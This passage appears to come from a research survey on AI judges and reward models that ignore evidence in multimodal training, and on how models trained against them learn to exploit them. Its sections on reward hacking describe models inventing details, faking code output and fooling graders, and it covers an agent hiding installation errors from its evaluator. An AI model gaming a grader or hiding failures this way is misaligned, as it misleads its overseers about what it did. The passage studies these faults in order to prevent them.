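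Planted errors are easy to make because they need no image editor, but some can be detected from the text alone. The altered captions that Li and colleagues used to train their reward model include some with shuffled clauses and some with an ending taken from another caption. A reader can often spot both without the picture. However, their method trains very few weights, only 2,048 in the 2-billion-parameter version, and it compares each correct caption with all eight altered ones in a batch.

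### Paying a model to use its evidence

A more direct approach is to reward a model for using the right input. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* tried this in September 2026 on models that answer questions about video clips. It first measured which input drives the answer. For a question about sound, it takes two clips with different correct answers and combines their images and soundtracks in all four ways. It then records how far the model's preference between the two answers moves when the image or the audio changes:

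Shortcut Index = image effect / (image effect + audio effect)

Both effects are absolute values. The index should be 0 for a question about sound, but it was close to 0.5 for every model before the repair described below.

Four rewards used a judge to score the model's written description of what it saw and heard. Each run lasted 1,000 training steps and also rewarded correct answers and proper formatting.

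| What the judge does | Effect on questions about sound |
|---|---|
| Grades the description on an open scale | Strengthened only the image |
| Answers the question from the description alone; the reward is how much the description helps | Strengthened both, the image somewhat more |
| Answers from the description alone; the reward combines this answer's correctness with the model's own | Strengthened both, the image somewhat more |
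| Sees or hears the clip and rules whether the description is accurate and sufficient | Inconclusive, with fewer than half as many questions tested |

The changes were small, at most about 0.02 on the index. In the second and third designs, the judge isn't given the clip, so it can't determine whether the word "trumpet" in the description came from the soundtrack or from a trumpet on screen. When both are present, the model can get the reward by using either one. Training without any such reward also increased the image's influence about twice as much as the audio's.

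The proposed reward for passing a swap test had a different problem. Before training, the researchers checked four responses to each of 179 prompts, and none of the 716 responses would have earned the reward. They had kept each response's written reasoning and swapped the clip. If the reasoning already includes the statement that a trumpet is playing, the final answer follows from that statement, whatever the new soundtrack contains.

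The same problem affects judges that write an explanation before giving a verdict. A swap test must let such a judge write a new explanation for the new evidence. A swap reward therefore takes more compute, since the judge must generate its full output several times for each example.

*DeFacto* (2025) avoids this problem by treating each altered image as a separate example. When the image lacks the region needed to answer, the method rewards the model for answering "Unknown" and penalizes it for guessing. The penalty is larger if the guess is correct, because the model must have relied on something other than the missing evidence. This teaches a model to notice missing evidence, though not necessarily to compare a claim with evidence that is present.

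*Seeing What Should Be Heard* had more success with supervised training on the four combinations. For a question about sound, the soundtrack determines the correct answer. Each answer is correct for two of the four combinations, one with each image, so the correct answer can't be predicted from the image alone or from whether the image and sound come from the same clip. All the material is real, so it has no editing traces. The loss applies only to the answer, before any reasoning. Training took about three hours on four graphics processors.

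On 128 sets of held-out questions, the index fell from 0.559 to 0.224. When image and sound conflicted, the model's answers followed the sound 13.7 percentage points more often. A lighter version of the training, which swapped inputs in only one direction, kept about 80% of the improvement in the index. Leaving out one input at random, instead of swapping it, left the index about twice as high. The model evidently learned less from missing evidence than from contradictory evidence, which is a reason to prefer edited images to crops.

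### Withholding the evidence from the grader

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, take the opposite approach and hide evidence from the grader. A grader that sees the image may solve the task itself, and one that sees the correct answer may copy it. Either grader may then neglect the response and credit it with an answer it doesn't contain.

Their system starts with a list of criteria for each question, which stronger models write in advance with access to the image. Grading then takes one of two routes:

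- If a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a number, a time or a position in the picture, a language model reads the response and copies out the value. It sees neither the image nor the target. Ordinary code then compares the value with the target, and can tell that 2/3 equals 4/6.
- If a criterion needs interpretation, a language model compares the response with a written reference. It doesn't see the image.

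Some criteria are essential, and failing any of them reduces the whole reward to zero. This stops extra detail from making up for a wrong answer, a problem with judges that prefer the fuller response.

The grader was tested on 1,000 normal responses and 1,000 deliberately bad ones, 250 of each kind. The table shows how often it gave the bad ones undeserved credit.

| Grader's setup | No final answer | Plausible but wrong | Written to fool the grader | Accuracy on normal responses |
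|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and target hidden, code compares | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% | 95.0% |
| Image visible | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% | 94.9% |
| Nothing hidden | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% | 94.6% |
| No comparison by code | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% | 95.3% |

Accuracy on normal responses hardly differs, so an ordinary benchmark would not have shown the advantage of hiding the inputs. The advantage is modest, since with about three criteria per response, one percentage point is at most about eight criteria. It could still matter in training, because a model that finds an undeserved reward will produce more of whatever earned it. Even the best setup marked 18% of the criteria as met when the response was written to fool it, for example by describing the correct option in impressive jargon without naming it.

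Yu and colleagues used the grader to train Qwen3-VL-30B on three datasets. Averaged over 15 benchmarks, the model scored 73.5 before training, 76.4 to 77.4 with a reward for the final answer alone, and 77.7 to 78.2 with the new system. The gains of 0.8 to 1.7 points over the final-answer reward come from the whole system, including the detailed criteria, so they don't measure the effect of hiding the inputs alone. Training raised the grader's own accuracy on individual criteria from 71.7% to 95.0%.

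In this design, the models that write the criteria look at the image instead of the grader. If they misread it, the grader can't detect the error. If a response invents a detail that no criterion mentions, the grader has nothing to check it against. For the park photograph, a criterion such as "states that the name is not visible" would let the grader catch the invented name, but only if the models had included that criterion.

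### Costs, guarantees and faults

| Design | Extra cost | What ignoring the evidence earns |
|---|---|---|
| One response, original and altered image | Almost nothing for a crop; an editor and a checker for a local edit | Chance accuracy, unless the altered image is recognisable |
| Two responses, each true of one image | A second image and a second response | Chance accuracy for any preference based on text or image alone |
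| One image, responses with planted errors | Text edits and reinforcement learning | Up to 83% of the reward |
| Judge scores a description of the inputs | A judge call for every response | Possibly full reward |
| Evidence hidden from the grader, comparison by code | Writing and checking criteria for each question | Doesn't arise for definite values, because code always uses the target |

These guarantees cover only the training data. A reward model that does well on symmetric pairs must use the image for them, but it may still rely on wording when two responses differ in style. Developers also need ordinary pairs, because a pair with the same response on both sides can't train the model to judge helpfulness or clarity. A swap test on new responses would show whether the model uses the image for those too.

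If the judge never received the evidence, no training or grading design can fix the problem, though fixed-response training reveals it. If the judge received the evidence but can't read it, training on small edits may help, as the drop in judges' failures to see reported by Park and colleagues suggests. This training can't recover detail that the image encoder has already lost. Having another model write the criteria helps only if that model reads the image better than the judge does.

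Training on pairs that differ only in the evidence is the most direct way to correct a judge that sees the evidence but goes along with the response anyway. BIRCH and prompts to inspect the image address the same fault without training, but much of it remains.

The simplest fix for a judge that overrules a reference answer is probably to stop asking it whether the response is correct. Instead, a model can copy out the response's final answer, such as "Lando Norris", and a program can compare it with the reference. The model's own belief about who the right person is then has little chance to affect the score. This works for names and numbers. For longer answers, developers could train the judge to score the same response against two references, one that it matches and one that it contradicts, and include false references in the training. These examples are easy to make because changing a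 text reference requires no image editing. But a judge trained to accept false references could also become easier to mislead with a planted document, so the training should cover only evidence that the judge is supposed to trust.

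## What happens to a model trained against a judge that ignores evidence?

Using a judge to pick responses and using one to train a model both favour the responses with the highest scores. An error that affects few ordinary responses can therefore affect most of the favoured ones.

### A worked example of selection

Suppose a model answers a question about a photograph. Each response has a true quality, which depends on the photograph, and a plausibility, which a reader can see in the text alone. The judge gives plausibility four times as much weight:

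score = 0.8 × plausibility + 0.2 × quality

| Kind of response | Share of responses | Plausibility | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 50% | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Accurate | 45% | 6 | 8 | 6.4 |
| Contains an invented detail | 5% | 9 | 0 | 7.2 |

With best-of-n, the judge picks a response with an invented detail whenever at least one of the n responses contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ. The last column shows a judge that weights plausibility and quality equally.

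| n | Picks an invented detail | Average score | Average true quality | True quality, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.2 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 10% | 5.4 | 5.7 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 19% | 6.3 | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| 8 | 34% | 6.7 | 5.3 | 7.9 |
| 16 | 56% | 6.8 | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| 64 | 96% | 7.2 | 0.3 | 8.0 |

Selecting responses by the judge's score helps at first because it filters out vague ones. Further selection makes the responses worse, and by n = 64 nearly every chosen response contains an invented detail. The judge's average score rises throughout, so it doesn't show the decline. Accuracy on pairs is also little help in detecting the problem, because this judge prefers the better of two random responses of different kinds 83% of the time.

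The outcome changes when the weight on plausibility passes 8/11, or about 73%. Below that, the judge scores accurate responses above invented ones, and larger values of n bring the average quality closer to 8. The harm also depends on the most plausible responses being bad. If plausibility had nothing to do with quality, a judge that ignored the photograph would do no better or worse on average than a random pick. Some of Li and colleagues' best-of-64 results were worse than no selection, which shows that real reward models can do harm.

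Best-of-n can only choose among responses the model already writes. Reinforcement learning also changes how often the model writes each kind, so the share of responses with invented details could grow from 5% to more than half.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses a similar problem for human evaluators. An evaluator compares an agent's runs but sees only part of each one, such as a log. The evaluator forms a belief about what happened and tends to prefer the run with the higher expected value under that belief.

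Let G(s) be the true value of a run s. If developers fit a reward to these comparisons as though the evaluator had seen everything, the learned reward is, up to a constant,

G_obs(s) = average of G over the runs the evaluator believes may have taken place

This is the run's apparent value, and training maximises it. A run's overestimation is the amount by which its apparent value exceeds its true value, and its underestimation is the amount by which it falls short. Lang and colleagues define two faults by comparing a policy (a rule for choosing actions) with a reference policy:

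- **Deceptive inflation:** average overestimation is higher, and so is average apparent value.
- **Overjustification:** average underestimation is lower, but so is average true value.

In one of their examples, an agent installs software and can hide the error messages. Suppose, for illustration, that the installation works half the time. Success is worth 10, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −5 and no attempt 0. When the log is empty, the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it made no attempt.

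| Policy | Average true value | Average apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Install and hide errors | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Make no attempt | 0 | −1.0 |

Training favours hiding the errors, which is deceptive inflation, unless the evaluator thinks a silent log means a hidden failure at least 80% of the time. In Lang and colleagues' simulations of this example, the agent's behaviour switched at exactly the threshold their theory predicted.

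An evaluator that is too suspicious can also cause problems. Suppose a quiet, successful installation is worth 10, but the evaluator thinks silence is equally likely to mean that the agent skipped the job, so it scores the installation at 5. A long log that proves success annoys the evaluator and lowers the true value to 8. Training still favours the long log, a problem called overjustification.

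The main theorem assumes that the same run always looks the same to the evaluator. Take a policy that is best by apparent value but not by true value, and compare it with one that is best by true value but not by apparent value. The first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is a simple identity:

average apparent value = average true value + average overestimation − average underestimation

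Compared with the truly best policy, the policy that looks best to the evaluator gets a higher score but performs worse. The evaluator must therefore be overestimating performance more or underestimating it less. "Deceptive" here describes an effect on the evaluator, which the agent doesn't have to intend.

A learning algorithm can do better if it is given the evaluator's beliefs. In Lang and colleagues' small experiments, this approach found the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary training had failed. But in general, even a fully accurate description of those beliefs may not be enough, because different true values can produce identical comparisons.

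### Ignoring a log and never receiving it

A judge that gives the same score whatever the log contains behaves like a judge that never received the log. Lang and colleagues allow the evaluator's belief to be any probability distribution, including one that doesn't change with the log. The identity also holds for any score on the same scale as true value, so the theorem applies to this judge too. If a judge reads only a coding agent's report, a false "all tests pass" gets the same score as a true one. Training therefore doesn't push the model towards true reports, and if false ones take less work, it will push the model towards those.

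The comparison fails partly because an evaluator who knows the log is missing can be suspicious or ask for it, whereas developers who see the log in a judge's prompt may assume the judge checked it.

Judges also ignore evidence selectively. When a judge anchors on the response, the response's wording affects whether the judge uses the image. Lang and colleagues assume that observations depend only on the state of the environment, which excludes this influence, so training against a real judge could go worse than their theory suggests. But partial use of the evidence preserves some useful signal. Zou and colleagues' judges, for example, became more biased without the image.

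Missing evidence and ignored evidence also need different remedies. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests training the reward model only on what the human evaluator saw, so that it doesn't link the evaluator's preferences to events they never observed. *RLHS* (2025) proposes collecting feedback after the evaluator has experienced the outcome. Neither would help with a judge that disregards the evidence it receives. But developers can rescore old runs with a better judge, as long as the evidence was saved.

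### Training tolerates random errors

The strongest evidence that a faulty judge may do little harm comes from Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short Python programs, using unit tests as the verifier, and corrupted the test results. In their main experiment, they made a new random choice each time a problem came up, reversing every result for that problem with probability p.

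When trained without errors, the model scored 0.890 on validation problems late in training. With error rates up to 20%, it came within 1 percentage point of that score. It lost 1.4 points at 25%, 2.0 at 30%, and much more at 40% and above. The validation set had only 90 problems, and the uncertainty range at the 20% error rate runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Much of this tolerance comes from GRPO scoring programs relative to one another, so reversing all the results in a group reverses the learning signal. If this happens with probability p, the average signal is 1 − 2p times the original, or still 60% at p = 0.2. Separate errors on individual tests do more damage because they distort the comparison between programs. At a 10% error rate, the best validation score was 0.854 with separate errors and 0.891 with whole-group reversals, compared with 0.900 without errors.

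These errors don't depend on what the response says, so the model can't learn to cause them. Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled experiments don't model persistent blind spots. They also trained against two language-model judges that read the code and predicted the test results. The best validation score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. With the smaller judge, the validation score later fell to 0.652 while the judge's scores rose. These were single runs, but they look more like the selection example than like random noise.

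### Errors that depend on the wording

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true reward, bias and noise. Noise tends to average out over many responses, but training can make the model produce more of whatever the judge is biased toward.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested the difference in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (May 2026) by training two small models on decimal arithmetic with a verifier whose errors they controlled.

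| Verifier's error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower learning, similar final result |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final result |
| Accepts answers close to the correct one | Stalls below the normal result |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stalls below the normal result |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Falls to nearly zero |

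*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports final accuracies of 85.6% with a correct verifier, 64.3% with one that rewarded "Certainly" and 0.6% with one that rewarded "python". Accuracy fell further with "python" because that reward led the model to write code it couldn't run and make up the output, whereas a model can open with "Certainly" and still do the arithmetic properly.

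Egashira and colleagues measure this by averaging the true advantage of the responses that contain the trigger. Training collapses if these responses are common and worse than average, and tends to stall if they are better than average. The verifier's initial error rate predicts the outcome poorly. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but led to worse results.

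A judge that ignores an image makes errors that depend on the wording, so the same invented inscription gets credit every time. If the judge scores true and false claims alike, training doesn't favour true ones, and the model's truthfulness should stall. If false claims sound better, as in the park example, truthfulness should fall. The model doesn't need to find a strange phrase to exploit the judge. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained models against judges of school mathematics, and the models learned to exploit the judges with ordinary wrong solutions.

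Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from an error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the model can find and reproduce it. Models can do this with some systematic errors. In one study they review, weak unit tests raised the training reward without affecting accuracy on new problems. In another, a verifier without reference answers caught 68% of a weak generator's wrong responses but only 17% of a stronger one's. A judge may therefore be less accurate later in training than it was before training began.

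### What has happened in training

Few studies compare a model trained against a judge that uses its evidence with an otherwise identical model trained against a judge that ignores it. Gupta and Joshi searched for work up to September 2026 and report that no studies of agentic verification in training exist yet.

*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023) is an early attempt to fix the problem. In preliminary runs, the reward model sometimes failed to detect invented content. The paper therefore gives the reward model facts as text, such as five human captions of the image or written rationales for the correct answer, during both training and use. The reward model can then compare a response with other text instead of with an image.

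*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied how much the reward checked. The Qwen3-VL models had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. The simplest reward checked only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusals. The next also checked for keywords from a reference answer, and the last added a check for keywords for visual evidence. The table shows how often a much larger model classified the trained model's responses as reward hacking.

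| Trained model | Form only | With answer keywords | With visual keywords too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Checking the answer helped at every size, but rewarding visual keywords made things slightly worse. A model can mention an object without looking for it, so this reward appears to check the image but doesn't. On questions about charts, a vision-language judge that checked the visual evidence lowered the rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues attribute the different results to how reliable the verifier was, but the task also changed.

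In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of 1 if a verifier found no contradiction between the response and retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The share of false claims in the model's long answers fell by 39%, while the number of correct claims stayed about the same. Another reward based on documents gave partial credit for the share of supported claims. It also reduced false claims, but it lowered the model's score on a benchmark of general requests by 22.8%, compared with 1.4% for the all-or-nothing reward.

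### The same judge with and without a reference

The most direct comparison is in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (November 2026). Yue and Vance trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A correct answer earned 1, an abstention 0.5 and an incorrect answer 0. The judge, Qwen3.5-9B, graded with and without the reference answer. Without it, the judge at its default threshold accepted so many wrong answers that the models learned to answer every question, so Yue and Vance also tested stricter thresholds.

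The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on new questions from PopQA. True reward is the training reward recomputed with correct verdicts and multiplied by 100. The last column covers capitals of former states that the model knew before training.

| Source of the reward | True reward | Known capitals it refused to give |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 80.7 | – |
| Judge with reference | 85.9 | 0% |
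| Judge without reference, default threshold | 81.7 | 0% |
| Judge without reference, accepts 50% of answers | 74.3 | 88% |
| Judge without reference, accepts 35% of answers | 69.0 | 98% |
| Majority vote of the untrained model's own answers | 82.9 | 11% |

The strict judge rejected most correct answers about the capitals of former states, and the model learned to refuse such questions in general. The model had correctly answered only 12 questions about these capitals, out of 750 training questions in total, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers at its strictest threshold. In a separate test with a more lenient threshold, changing only those 12 verdicts by hand raised refusals from 5% to 90%. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the model could still correctly name 94% of the capitals it had refused to give. The problem didn't show up in overall accuracy or abstention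 rates.

The reference answer helped less in other ways. Better-informed graders added only about one correct answer per hundred new questions, and on another dataset, the strictest judge without a reference came close to the judge with one (63.8 against 65.1). A reward based on the model's own majority vote, with no outside evidence, also did fairly well. Withholding evidence from a judge is therefore not always harmful, but it can be very harmful when the errors cluster in a recognisable kind of question. This experiment withheld the reference instead of using a judge that had it and ignored it, and the trained models had no evidence of their own to consult.

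### Models that stop using their own evidence

A reward that doesn't depend on evidence can also lead the trained model to neglect it. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) trained a medical agent that retrieves documents before answering. When the reward depended only on outcomes, accuracy rose but faithfulness to the documents fell. Replacing the documents with irrelevant text lowered this agent's accuracy by only 5 points, compared with 17 for an agent also rewarded for faithfulness. The first agent still retrieved documents, so its answers looked better supported than they were.

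Rewarding retrieval too heavily can lead a model to invent more content. A customer-support agent in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) answered from memorised patterns until developers rewarded it for fetching the relevant sections. Doubling the weight of that reward raised the rate of invented content to 30.7%, possibly because the agent could then reach the maximum reward with answers that were less well supported.

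In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL models on geometry problems with either the real images or plain grey ones. The verifier checked only the final answer and the format. When tested with real images, the models trained on grey images had improved about half as much as those trained on real images at 3 billion parameters, and nearly four fifths as much at 7 billion. Much of the improvement therefore didn't require the real images during training.

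During longer training with real images, the 3-billion-parameter model's benchmark accuracy rose from 17.5% to about 44% over 400 steps. This gain hid a decline on a swap test, in which the model had to read a named point in two versions of a plot. Its accuracy on that test fell from 45.5% to about 41%.

Ye and colleagues then kept the same kind of reward but changed the questions so that the model had to find an unnamed point in the image, such as the lowest one. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on new and more crowded plots rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 training steps and 87.5% after 100. Training on grey images for 30 steps gave almost no improvement. When they supplied the real images with a caption that answered the question, the gain shrank by nearly two thirds.
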